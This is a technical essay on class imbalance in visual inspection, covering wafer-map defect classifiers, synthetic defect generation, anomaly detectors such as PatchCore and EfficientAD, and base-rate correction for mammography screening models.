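The published figures imply a test set of about 11,000 maps, some 3,700 of them with defects. The network mislabelled about 430 of the defective maps. The precision for "none" implies that the network labelled about 150 of these, about a third, as "none" and gave the other 280 the wrong defect label. The figures don't show how many of the 150 came from each defect class, but Scratch, Loc and Edge-Loc account for three-quarters of all the misclassified defects.

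The network missed about half of the donuts and half of the scratches, apparently for different reasons. It used the label "Donut" only 57 times per 100 real donuts, and nearly all of those labels were correct. A base-rate offset would produce this result, and balanced training raised the sensitivity for donuts to 0.834. The network used the label "Scratch" more often than there were scratches, and more than half of those labels were wrong. A bias against the label can't explain that, so the network must have been poor at recognizing scratches. Balanced training helped much less with scratches than with donuts.

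Scratches are also hard to classify when "none" is not an option. Tolani trained a network on the eight defect classes alone, and its F-scores were again lowest for Scratch (0.699) and Loc (0.766). Some labels are debatable too. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) shows a map labelled "Scratch" whose short mark touches the wafer's edge, so "Edge" or "Local" would be equally plausible.

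A defect's rarity is a poor predictor of whether a network will miss it. Near-full is by far the rarest class, but its failed dies cover almost the whole wafer, which is strong enough evidence to overcome a large offset. The sensitivity of 0.985 for this class can't be exact, because the test set had only about 30 near-full maps and a single error would lower sensitivity from 1 to 0.967.

In 1,000 wafers with the class mix of WM-811K, balanced training would label about 6 more defects correctly but also raise about 21 more false alarms. That may well be worthwhile, since Shin and Yoo estimate that catching a pattern can save hundreds of millions to billions of won per incident, while an inspector earns about 50 million won a year. A factory could get a similar trade-off from the original network by sending an engineer every map with a "none" score below some cut-off, though the paper does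 not test this.

The paper's own system instead replaces the network's final layer with 36 small classifiers, each of which decides between two of the nine classes, and combines their votes. Only 8 of the 36 involve "none". Sensitivity for Scratch rose from 0.334 with an ordinary final layer to 0.765 with the pairwise classifiers. The gain is large, but errors in the paper make it hard to rely on. For example, the paper reports a sensitivity of 0.907 for "none", but the precision and F-score it reports imply 0.997.

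### Test sets without "none"

Many studies avoid the surplus of normal maps by leaving them out. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Wafer map failure pattern classification using geometric transformation-invariant convolutional neural network*, divide earlier work into studies that use all nine classes and studies that leave out "none", "Near-full" or both. Their own study used seven classes in equal numbers. *Wafer defect recognition method based on multi-scale feature fusion* used only the 25,519 maps with defects. Choi, Im and colleagues (2026) used the same 25,519 maps in *Noise-Robust Wafer Map Defect Classification via CNN-ESN Hybrid Architecture*, and they call using only maps with defects the standard approach. They argue that most wafers are normal, so the main aim is to identify the type of defect when there is one.

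Naming the type of defect is the second half of an inspector's job. The inspector first has to pick out the defective wafers, and a network trained without examples of the "none" class can't do that. Given 1,000 wafers with WM-811K's class mix, it would assign a defect to all 852 that have no pattern.

The test set also affects what an accuracy figure means. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) kept all nine classes in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Like Tolani, they put all the wafers from a given lot in either the training data or the test data.

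| Study | Test set | Accuracy of always giving the commonest label | Reported accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and Yoo, MobileNetV3 | Nine classes, natural mix | 85.2% | 98.0% | 0.895 |
| Jia and colleagues, DenseNet121 | Nine classes, natural mix, lots kept apart | about 85% | 96.2% | 0.853 |
| *A hybrid system*, full version | Nine classes, fewer "none" maps | 66.6% | 98.6% | 0.944 |
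| Tolani | Eight classes, lots kept apart | 37.9% | 89.5% | 0.856 |
| Jeong and colleagues, best network | Seven equal classes | 14.3% | 90.8% | not reported |

Jia and colleagues report an accuracy nearly seven points higher than Tolani's, but their macro-F1 is almost the same. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a large class of easy "none" maps would produce this pattern. Leaving out "none" therefore lowers the reported accuracy, even though it makes the task easier. Tolani's 89.5% is a bigger improvement over always guessing the most common label than Shin and Yoo's 98.0%.

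Balancing the test set can push accuracy the other way. Jia and colleagues cite a network by Khatun and colleagues that reached 99.88% on a balanced subset. With only 149 Near-full maps, a balanced set of nine classes can hold at most 1,341 different maps across training and testing. Scoring 99.88% in a single test requires at least 800 test maps, because one error in a smaller set would lower accuracy further. That would leave at most 541 maps for training. The subset therefore probably left out some classes or included copies, which could have leaked from the training set into the test set.

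In another wafer collection, MixedWM38, which includes maps with several defects at once, 97.4% of the 38,015 maps are defective. *Efficient Patch-Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling* (2026) points out that this is the reverse of the usual mix in industry.

Keeping lots apart doesn't remove every shortcut. Tolani found 92 identical maps in both WM-811K's supplied training set and its test set, and grouped the lots so that no map appeared in both. He then erased all the failed dies, leaving only the outline and layout of the wafer. The network still reached an F-score of 0.900 for Edge-Ring and 0.723 for Center. Different products have different layouts, and some products are apparently prone to particular defects, so a network can do well partly by recognizing the product.

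### Making more positives

Several remedies add defective maps to the training data. The simplest is to add altered copies of real ones. Shin and Yoo did this with random rotation, reflection, cropping, erasing and blurring until each defect class had 10,000 training maps. The Near-full class started with 119 maps, so each was the source of about 84 training maps. They left the "none" class at 117,945 maps, and its share of the training set fell from 85% to 60%.

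Rotating or reflecting a wafer map is safe because a scratch is still a scratch in any orientation. The other alterations can make a label wrong. Cropping may cut off the edge that defines an Edge-Ring pattern, and erasing may remove the only cluster on a Loc map. Blurring produces values between "working" and "failed" that no die can have.

A second method pastes a defect onto a good image. Some versions need no real defects; CutPaste makes an artificial one by copying a patch of a good image to another place in the same image. On wafers, pasting real defect patterns could also weaken the shortcut that Tolani found, because the same scratch could appear on every layout.

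Generative adversarial networks produce new images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images, while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are hard to tell from real ones. In *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note two common problems, that training can be unstable and that the generator may settle on a few kinds of image. They consider diffusion models better in quality and variety, but note that they need more computation.

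### A diffusion pipeline step by step

Feng and colleagues generate defects on photographs of manufactured parts, using a diffusion model that has seen only good ones.

1. They add random noise to a good image in many small steps. Each step computes

   new image = √(1 − β) × old image + √β × noise

   where β is a small number set in advance for that step. After enough steps, only noise remains.

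2. A neural network learns to reverse the steps. Given a noisy image, it estimates the slightly less noisy one before it. Repeating this turns noise into a picture of a good part.

3. To make a flaw, they disturb the reverse process with extra noise of constant strength. The result is an image P that looks abnormal all over.

4. A separate program draws Perlin noise, a random pattern with smooth transitions like those of clouds. A cut-off turns it into a mask of irregular patches.

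5. They blend P into a good image I inside the mask and leave the rest of I unchanged. Each pixel inside the mask becomes

   (1 − δ) × I + δ × P

   where δ sets how opaque the flaw is. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.60 in the good image and 0.20 in the abnormal one, δ = 0.7 gives 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.32.

The mask also records which pixels are defective, so nobody has to outline the flaw by hand. Feng and colleagues train a detector with the good image, the flawed image and the mask together.

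The blending step would not work on wafer maps without changes. Averaging a working die (1) and a failed die (2) gives 1.5, which doesn't correspond to any die state. A wafer version would have to copy each die's value unchanged.

### Results on real test maps

The best way to test synthetic defects is to train the same network with and without them and compare the results on the same real maps. Shin and Yoo tested on real maps in their natural proportions, but they did not report a run without the added copies. Their results do show why the test maps have to be real.

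| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.895 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.895 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.952 | 0.892 |

The validation maps apparently came from the enlarged training set, so they included altered copies. On real maps, macro-F1 was six or seven points lower, while accuracy was slightly higher, helped by the larger share of "none". The change in class mix can't explain the whole drop, because sensitivity doesn't depend on class mix and it fell too. MobileNetV3's validation macro-F1 of 0.959 requires an average sensitivity of at least 0.918, even with perfect precision, but its average sensitivity on the real test maps was 0.885. The most likely explanation is that altered copies of the same wafer were in both the training and validation data,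 the same leak that oversampling before the split causes.

The evidence for adversarial networks is an indirect comparison. Shin and Yoo list an earlier system that enlarged the data with an adversarial network called G2LGAN, then trained MobileNetV2 and got an F-score of 0.930. Their own MobileNetV2, trained with altered copies, got 0.886. Generated maps may therefore be better than altered ones, but the two results come from different experiments, and different test sets could explain the gap.

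*Wafer Defect Recognition for Industrial Inspection* mentions a network that reached about 87.8% accuracy with a few real maps and many synthetic ones. Without the accuracy with the real maps alone, we can't tell whether the synthetic maps helped.

A simpler remedy also gave a large gain. Choi and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, so an error on a Near-full map counted about 65 times as much as one on an Edge-Ring map. Sensitivity for rare classes rose from below 40% to above 70%. This required no new images, so any claim that synthetic defects help also needs a comparison with re-weighting. Choi and colleagues do not report how precision changed, so the gain may be partly a shift in the offset between classes.

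### What synthetic defects can and cannot add

Synthetic defects can improve a network's ranking only if they add true information that the real training maps lack. Rotation does, and Jeong and colleagues give a good estimate of how much it may help. They built a network whose output barely changes when the wafer is turned or reflected. It first adds up the failed dies along parallel lines at every angle (a Radon transform), so turning the wafer only shifts the result sideways. They trained this network and an ordinary one 20 times each on equal numbers of seven defect types.

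| Training maps | Ordinary network | Network that allows for rotation and reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 74.8% |
| 200 | 65.4% | 79.2% |
| 800 | 72.2% | 85.8% |
| 3,200 | 78.9% | 89.7% |

With 200 maps, the second network was as accurate as the ordinary one with 3,200. Adding rotated and reflected copies to an ordinary network's training set should give some of this benefit, but perhaps not all, because the Radon transform may help in other ways. Jeong and colleagues also report 90.8% accuracy with 6,400 training maps, but dividing that many equally among seven classes would take 914 donut maps, and WM-811K has only 555. The training set must therefore have included repeats or been unbalanced.

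A generator that learns from defects is less useful when defects are scarce. If it is trained on 119 Near-full maps, it can combine their features in new ways, but the data doesn't show what a map from an unseen cause of failure would look like. It may also reproduce the 119 maps with small changes, and a network trained on the results would then memorize the same few cases more thoroughly. Near-full maps all look alike, but scratches vary far more in length, shape and position, so the risk of missing some forms is greater for scratches.

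Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by generating flaws without using real defects, but these flaws are guesses at what real defects look like. They have no defect type, so they can help train a detector to flag defects but not a classifier to recognize scratches. Their shapes come from Perlin noise, which produces rounded patches more readily than long thin lines.

New kinds of defect are a harder problem for a classifier with fixed labels. Shin and Yoo acknowledge that their classifier has difficulty recognizing a new pattern, and it also gives only one label to a wafer with two patterns. Generating more examples of the eight known patterns doesn't add a label for a new one. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with new defects across industrial inspection,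 where production keeps introducing new anomalies while the training data stay fixed.

Synthetic data can still help find an unknown defect if the network's task is to mark unusual areas instead of naming them. Shin and Yoo describe work by Nakazawa and Kulkarni, who trained a network on synthetic maps of eight basic patterns and found that it also detected a new one. This can work when the new defect resembles the old ones in some way, but an engineer still has to work out what the defect is.

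### Photographs of manufactured parts

Jia and colleagues also tested classifiers on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 products and materials, such as screws, leather and transistors. They pooled 4,096 good and 1,258 defective images and split them randomly into training and test sets. A classifier that always answered "good" would be 76.5% accurate.

The imbalance in the photographs is much milder than in WM-811K, but a vision transformer (a design that learns from scratch which parts of an image to compare) reached a balanced accuracy of only 55% on them, where guessing gives 50%. On the wafer maps, a small vision transformer without pretraining averaged 79.9% over nine classes. A shortage of defective examples could explain the lower score on the photographs, since 1,258 defective images spread over 15 products leave about 84 for each, covering several kinds of flaw. The class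 ratio can't explain it, because the photographs are the more balanced collection. They are also larger and more varied than wafer maps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Jia and colleagues addressed the shortage by starting from networks pretrained on everyday photographs.

Feng and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.984 on MVTec AD with their synthetic flaws and a pretrained network, against 0.964 for the best of the seven systems they compared it with. Their detection network was also new, so the gain may not come from the diffusion model. For screws, however, the AUROC was 0.860, below the 0.884 of an older system.

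## Factory inspection trained only on good parts

An anomaly detection program trains only on images of good parts and flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of real or artificial defects. Because the surplus of normal images is the training set, there is no class imbalance or base-rate offset. The program can also catch kinds of defects nobody has seen before.

A detector trained only on good parts can't estimate one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio, because good images don't show how common an appearance is among defective parts. It has to treat everything unusual as suspicious, so it may rank a rare but harmless reflection as more suspicious than a crack that resembles the normal grain of the material.

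### PatchCore: distance to the nearest good patch

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with patches from images of good parts.

1. A network pretrained on everyday photographs processes each good image, with no further training. PatchCore reads the output of two middle layers, which describes each patch as a list of numbers. The last layers would be less useful because they lose fine detail and are specialized in everyday objects.

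2. PatchCore averages each description with those of the surrounding patches, so that small shifts in the part's position matter less.

3. It stores the descriptions from all the good images, then thins them out. It repeatedly keeps the patch that is farthest from those already kept, until 25%, 10% or 1% remain. Thinning at random would lose more of the rare but normal appearances.

4. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The largest of these distances, d, is the raw score, since one bad patch is enough to make a part defective.

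5. It multiplies the raw score by

   1 − e^d / (sum of e^dᵢ)

   where the dᵢ are the distances from the suspicious patch to its nearest stored patch and to that stored patch's closest neighbours.

The last step raises the score if the nearest match is itself unusual among good parts. For a sum with three terms, distances of 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 mean the match comes from a dense cluster of good patches, and the final score is 1.40. If the distances are 2.0, 4.0 and 5.0, the match is isolated and the score is 1.93.

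PatchCore needs few good images. On MVTec AD, its average AUROC was 0.841 with one good image per product, 0.955 with 16, 0.977 with 50 and 0.991 with the full training sets, which average about 240 images per product.

### EfficientAD: a student that fails on defects

*EfficientAD* (Batzner, Heckler and König, 2023) uses two small networks of the same design, a teacher and a student. The teacher first learns to reproduce a much larger network's descriptions of everyday photographs. Each teacher output describes a patch of 33 × 33 pixels. The student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on images of good parts.

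The student was not trained on scratches, so its output for a scratched patch usually doesn't match the teacher's. A patch's score is the mean squared difference between the two outputs. If the teacher's output for a clean patch is (1.0, 0.2) and the student's is (0.9, 0.3), the score is 0.01. If their outputs for a scratched patch are (2.0, −0.6) and (1.1, 0.2), the score is 0.725.

This works only if the student does not match the teacher on defects. Batzner and colleagues observe that training on more defect-free images can help the student match the teacher there too, which hides the defects. To prevent this, they train the student only on the largest 0.1% of the differences in each image. They also show it everyday photographs and penalize any nonzero output. Averaged over three collections, the first change raised AUROC by 0.010 and the second by 0.004.

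The student processes one patch at a time, so it can't detect that a device has two cables where it should have one. To catch such errors, EfficientAD adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses the whole image into 64 numbers and rebuilds the teacher's output from them. Because the autoencoder was trained on images with one cable, it usually fails to rebuild two. But it also blurs fine detail on good parts, which would cause false alarms. The student therefore learns to predict the autoencoder's output, including the blur, and the difference between the prediction and the actual output gives another score for each location.

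EfficientAD rescales the two sets of scores using held-out good images, so that noise in one can't hide a defect in the other. It then averages the two sets and takes the highest value as the image's score. The larger of its two versions also reached an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD and took 4.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 32 for PatchCore on the same hardware.

### What 0.991 means on MVTec AD

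The MVTec AD dataset has 3,629 training images, all of good parts, and a test set with 467 images of good parts and 1,258 of defective ones. The defects fall into 73 types, according to *Multi-AD* (2026), a paper that proposes a detector for both medical and industrial images.

With the threshold that gave the best F-score on the test images, PatchCore missed 23 defective parts (a sensitivity of 98.2%) and flagged 19 good ones (a false alarm rate of 4.1%). In a factory where one part in 1,000 is defective, the same rates would produce about 41 false alarms for every defect caught. A factory would set a higher threshold and miss more defects, but MVTec AD has too few good test images to measure how many more. It has only about 31 per product, so a single false alarm is a rate of about 3%.

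The collection is also barely useful now for comparing detectors, because few of its test images are still misclassified. Batzner and colleagues warn that researchers who develop a method on MVTec AD alone risk fitting its design to those few images. They found that one rival system checked its performance on the test images throughout training and reported the best result. When they chose EfficientAD's stopping point the same way, its AUROC rose from 0.991 to 0.998.

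### Harder collections

*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents eight new inspection tasks with more than 8,000 images. The tasks include transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and good parts that vary a lot. Some test images are lit differently from the training images. The software company MVTec keeps the labels for part of the test set secret and scores submissions on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a model on the test images.

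The best detectors averaged below 60% on this collection, measured by AU-PRO rather than AUROC. AU-PRO measures how completely a detector marks each defective region while falsely marking few good pixels. PatchCore's AU-PRO on MVTec AD was about 93%, but the two scores are comparable only if both allow the same share of falsely marked pixels. The usual limit on MVTec AD is a generous 30%, and a stricter limit lowers the score.

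*ISP-AD* (Krassnig and Gruber, 2025) uses AUROC to compare EfficientAD with three other detectors that train without real defects. U-Flow models how common each appearance is among good patches, GLASS adds artificial flaws during training, and DDAD rebuilds the image with a diffusion model and compares it with the original. Krassnig and Gruber photographed screen-printed decorative car parts on a production line under three kinds of light and cut the pictures into patches. Dark-field light shows printing faults, transmitted light shows pinholes, and bright-field light shows scratches and the streaks left by the blade that spreads the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

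| Detector | AUROC, dark-field | AUROC, transmitted light | AUROC, bright-field | Bright-field defects found (of 74) | Good bright-field patches flagged (of 1,916) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.926 | 0.991 | 0.855 | 21 | 33 |
| U-Flow | 0.959 | 0.999 | 0.924 | 39 | 41 |
| GLASS | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.874 | 36 | 90 |
| DDAD | 0.919 | 0.982 | 0.909 | 41 | 97 |

Krassnig and Gruber note that the makers of MVTec AD produced its defects by hand and photographed most of them under carefully controlled light. But the move from laboratory to factory can't fully explain the difference in scores, because EfficientAD scored as well under transmitted light as it had on MVTec AD. Pinholes and misaligned patterns stand out under transmitted light, whereas under bright-field light many defects are faint and reflections vary between good parts. A factory may therefore gain more from changing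 the lighting than the detector.

The detectors might also do better with more data and tuning, because Krassnig and Gruber used mostly default settings and at most 500 good patches for each type of lighting.

### How many defects a classifier needs

A factory that collects defective parts eventually has enough of them for a classifier trained on both classes to do better than one trained only on good parts. Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, looked for that point with simulated data. Each example was a set of 2 or 10 measurements. The good examples formed three clusters, and the faulty ones lay in a shell around them.

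Wheat and colleagues compared 14 methods: six that trained only on good examples, four classifiers that trained on both good and faulty examples, and four hybrids. The training sets had 1,000 to 10,000 examples, with fault rates from 0.05% to 20%. The test sets had 40,960 examples, half of them faulty. Because they had written the formulas that generated the data, Wheat and colleagues could calculate the best possible AUROC, which was 0.99.

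The table shows the range that covered 95% of the simulations with 10 measurements and a fault rate of 0.5%. The nearest-neighbour method scores an example by its distance to the closest good examples, much as PatchCore does with patches. XGBOD is a hybrid that feeds the scores of detectors trained only on good examples into boosted decision trees.

| Faults in training set | Nearest neighbours (good only) | XGBOD (hybrid) | Support vector machine (both classes) |
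|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.954–0.975 | 0.870–0.963 | 0.355–0.922 |
| 10 of 2,000 | 0.965–0.975 | 0.885–0.971 | 0.514–0.951 |
| 25 of 5,000 | 0.968–0.974 | 0.947–0.977 | 0.917–0.967 |
| 50 of 10,000 | 0.969–0.974 | 0.967–0.981 | 0.948–0.975 |

In every setting, across all fault rates, good-only methods were best with 20 faults or fewer, and methods that used the faults were best with 50 or more. With 10 measurements, the hybrids became the best methods at 40 faults, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 10,000. Extra good examples rarely made a significant difference. The number of faults therefore mattered more than their share of the training set. The same was true of COVID-19 images in the experiment by Davidian and colleagues.

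Switching too early hurts performance far more than switching too late. With five faults, the support vector machine sometimes did worse than guessing, while with 50, XGBOD beat nearest neighbours by less than 0.01.

A factory also can't easily tell which method is best for its own data. Wheat and colleagues compared the groups by the best test result in each, but a factory doesn't have test results and would have to rely on validation scores. With five faults and five rounds of validation, each round contains only one fault. For the smallest training sets, the method with the best validation score could do 0.13 worse in testing with 10 measurements and 0.48 worse with 2.

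The crossover of 20 to 50 faults may not hold for images. A network extracts hundreds or thousands of features from an image, many of them irrelevant to the defect, while every measurement in the simulation was useful. The simulated faults also surrounded the good examples on all sides, so a classifier could learn little about the rest from a few of them. Real defects may come in only a few kinds, which would make a small number of examples more informative. But new kinds of defect can also appear in a factory after training, and the simulation did not include any.

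### Adding real defects to synthetic ones

ISP-AD allows a rough check on real images. Krassnig and Gruber trained a ResNet-18 on up to 100,000 good patches and an equal number with artificial flaws, which were wandering lines and spots drawn by a program. They then replaced about one training patch in 32 with a real defective one. The first row of the table shows the best detector trained without real defects for each type of lighting, GLASS for dark-field and U-Flow for bright-field.

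| Training | Dark-field defects found (of 95) | Good dark-field patches flagged (of 1,470) | Bright-field defects found (of 74) | Good bright-field patches flagged (of 1,916) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best anomaly detector | 88 | 14 | 39 | 41 |
| Synthetic defects only | 73 | 11 | 46 | 11 |
| Synthetic and 10 real (9 for bright-field) | 80 | 1 | 69 | 4 |
| Synthetic and 172 real (146 for bright-field) | 91 | 3 | 72 | 4 |

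Adding nine real defects to the synthetic training data raised the number of defects found under bright-field light from 46 to 69. The type of defect mattered more than the number added. Nine patches with small spots or scratches raised the number found only to 49, while nine with flaws spread over a wide area raised it to 68. The drawing program couldn't imitate the ink streaks, and 23 of the 28 defects missed after purely synthetic training were widespread flaws.

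Krassnig and Gruber also trained the network on real defects without synthetic ones. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for guessing. Under dark-field light, the network scored 0.70 with 10 real defects and 0.91 with 172, compared with 0.89 for GLASS. It therefore overtook GLASS somewhere between 10 and 172 defects, which is consistent with the simulation but very imprecise. Under bright-field light, the network was already ahead of U-Flow with nine real defects, scoring 0.56 or 0.65, depending on the kind of defect, compared with 0.49.

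The comparison favours the classifiers, which had up to 200 times as many good patches to learn from. Krassnig and Gruber used the test images to choose all the thresholds and to decide which version of each classifier to keep. Each result comes from one random selection of defects. Still, the bright-field gap is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

### Thresholds and false alarms

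An anomaly score is a distance, not a probability, so it has no natural threshold such as 0.5, and the cost formula can't provide one either. A factory can control the false alarm rate using good parts alone, for example by setting the threshold at the score that 1% of held-out good images exceed. Having many good images helps when the target rate is low, because 0.1% of 10,000 images is ten images, while 0.1% of 500 is less than one.

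The share of defects a threshold will miss can't be estimated from good parts alone. Even if a detector catches all 20 defects in a test set, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Wheat and colleagues found that validation data predicted the miss rate much less accurately than it predicted AUROC, and they advise caution in relying on miss-rate estimates.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and one part in 1,000 is defective. Of 100,000 parts, 100 are defective, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 good parts, or 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1%.

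The detector may still be worth having. If a person rechecks every flagged part, they examine 1,094 parts instead of 100,000, and five defects get through. If the factory scraps flagged parts unchecked, it throws away more than ten good parts for each defect it stops.

False-alarm rates measured on patches can also understate how often a detector rejects good parts. If a part consists of 100 patches and each good patch has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a detector that rejects a part after any alarm will reject 18% of good parts.

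Most of PatchCore's 19 false alarms on MVTec AD came from good parts that varied a lot or had marks that the labellers could have called defects. In ISP-AD, false alarms were common where the printed pattern varied and along the edges of masked areas. Alzarooni and colleagues describe the same difficulty across industry, since manufacturing leaves surface marks that are hard to tell from defects. Detectors also miss faint fibres and small pinholes that blend into the printed pattern. Batzner and colleagues report that EfficientAD still has difficulty detecting a screw that is two millimetres too long, and they recommend conventional measurement instead. Lowering the threshold to catch such defects also flags more harmless variation.

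### A two-stage pipeline for shaver parts

Anomaly detectors also don't identify the type of defect. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector with a classifier to inspect the printing on Philips electric shavers.

The system isolates the shaver's body in the picture, checks the print and passes the image to EfficientAD, which was trained on 50 good images. The system accepts parts with an anomaly score below a threshold. A classifier sorts the rest into fingerprints, smudges and interrupted print, and sends those it is unsure about to a person. One version of the classifier measures its uncertainty by running several times with slightly different random weights and checking how much the answers differ. The other compares the answers of five separately trained networks.

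The classifier had only 10 to 15 real training images of each defect, so the team added synthetic ones from a diffusion model. The random-weights version correctly classified 16 of 24 test defects when trained on 50 images per class and 20 when trained on 500. The gain is encouraging but could be chance. The ECE was no better with 500 images (0.245) than with 50 (0.237), which is a concern because the system relies on accurate estimates of its uncertainty. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues have not yet evaluated the whole pipeline.

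Running the detector before the classifier makes sense because defects are much more common among the parts it flags. In the example above, one part in 1,000 is defective overall, compared with about one in 12 flagged parts. But the other 11 are good, and the shaver classifier was trained only on defects. It has no label for a false alarm, so it must either name a defect that isn't there or send the part to a person. Training it on good parts that EfficientAD had wrongly flagged would address this. As in UGIVIA's chest X-ray system, the second stage can't correct anything the first stage wrongly accepts.

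### Normal scans in medicine

The factory results give reasons to doubt that detectors trained only on normal scans can match supervised ones, though the question remains open. Good parts from one production line are nearly identical, while healthy people differ in age and build, and many have scars or implants. This harmless variation should cause more false alarms on scans than on factory parts.

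Medical collections also often contain far more than the 20 to 50 positives at which supervised methods began to perform better in the simulation. Even hernia, the rarest label in ChestX-ray14, has more than 200 positive films. Training on normal scans alone looks more promising for diseases with only a few examples and for findings that no label covers.

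## Breast cancer screening, where cancer is rarer in use than in training

Breast screening programmes have found enough cancers over the years for developers to train classifiers on images with and without cancer. Developers usually make cancers far more common in the training data than in any clinic, so that the classifier has more of them to learn from. As a result, its scores overstate the chance of cancer in women who attend screening.

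### Cancer rates in clinics and in training data

In England, screening found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000 women screened (NHS England, *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high*, 2026). In Germany, the rate was 6.2 per 1,000 among 461,818 women (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial of 105,915 women, the rate was 5.0 per 1,000 with standard reading and 6.4 with AI support (reported in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

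These figures leave out the cancers that screening missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google classifier on the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 115,973 women in the English health service. Screening had found cancer in 0.8% of them. Another 0.3% had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed before the next screening was due, and 0.7% had a cancer that the next screening found about three years later. The base rate is 0.8% or 1.7%, depending on whether these later cancers count as positives. The classifier's sensitivity was 91% for the cancers found at the original screening and 54% for all the cancers combined.

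Cancers are more common in the public collections. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) used two of them in *TRUST*. RSNA, from a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America, has 486 cancers in 11,913 exams (4.1%), a share its makers deliberately raised. NLBS, from a Canadian provincial programme, has 149 in 5,997 (2.5%). The team raised the share further, to 25%, by putting 20 cancer images and 60 cancer-free ones in every training batch. In Herlev, a collection of Pap smear images for cervical screening, 74% of the images are abnormal. Albzour and Lam (2026) point out in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* that this is the reverse of real screening.

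### Correcting a score for a new base rate

If a network trained at a base rate of π₀ and the clinic's base rate is π₁, the correction is

new logit = old logit + log(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − log(π₀ / (1 − π₀))

This removes the old base-rate offset and adds the new one. For a network trained at 20% and used at 0.6%:

1. The odds of cancer in training were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the logarithm of that is −1.39.
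2. The odds in the clinic are 0.006/0.994 = 0.00604, and the logarithm is −5.11.
3. The difference is −5.11 + 1.39 = −3.72. Adding it to a logit divides the odds by about 41.
4. A score of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. The corrected logit is −1.53, which gives a probability of 0.18.

| Original score | Corrected probability of cancer |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.976 | 0.50 |
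| 0.99 | 0.71 |

Suppose a clinic wants to recall every woman whose risk of cancer is at least 5% for more tests. It can correct the scores and use a threshold of 0.05, or keep the original scores and use a threshold of 0.69. If it keeps the original scores and the default threshold of 0.5, it recalls women with a risk as low as 2.4%, which makes sense only if missing a cancer is at least 41 times as bad as a false alarm.

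The value of π₀ has to be the share of cancers in the training batches. In RSNA, 2.1% of the images come from a breast with cancer. Using that figure for a network trained on batches with 25% cancers would leave the odds of cancer 15 times too high.

The correction worked well for a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms, which are electrical recordings rather than images. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, it reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates across twelve outputs from 0.251 to 0.014, without labels from the new hospital. For aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, the Brier score went from 4.5 times that of always predicting the base rate to 5% better than that baseline. The researchers set π₁ to the base rate in the model's training data. Platt scaling on local patients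 did better where the hospital's own rate was furthest from the training rate.

### When the images change too

The correction is right only if cancers look the same in the clinic as in training and healthy breasts do too.

In the health service study, Kelly and colleagues set the Google classifier's threshold on mammograms from 2016, then ran it in the background at two screening services in 2023 and 2024. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Screening found cancer in 0.79% of women at these services in both periods, so a new base rate can't be the reason, and correcting for it would have changed almost nothing. The classifier's AUROC was also unchanged at 0.98, so it ranked breasts as well as before, but its threshold was wrong for the newer mammograms.

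New scanners were probably part of the cause. In the older data, the classifier recalled 6.3% of women X-rayed on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those X-rayed on a newer Hologic model. Even if cancer had been one percentage point more common in the second group, that would explain at most one point of the 4.6-point difference.

After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The classifier's recall rate fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other. The first reader's rate was 4.7% at both, so the new threshold missed the target at the second service.

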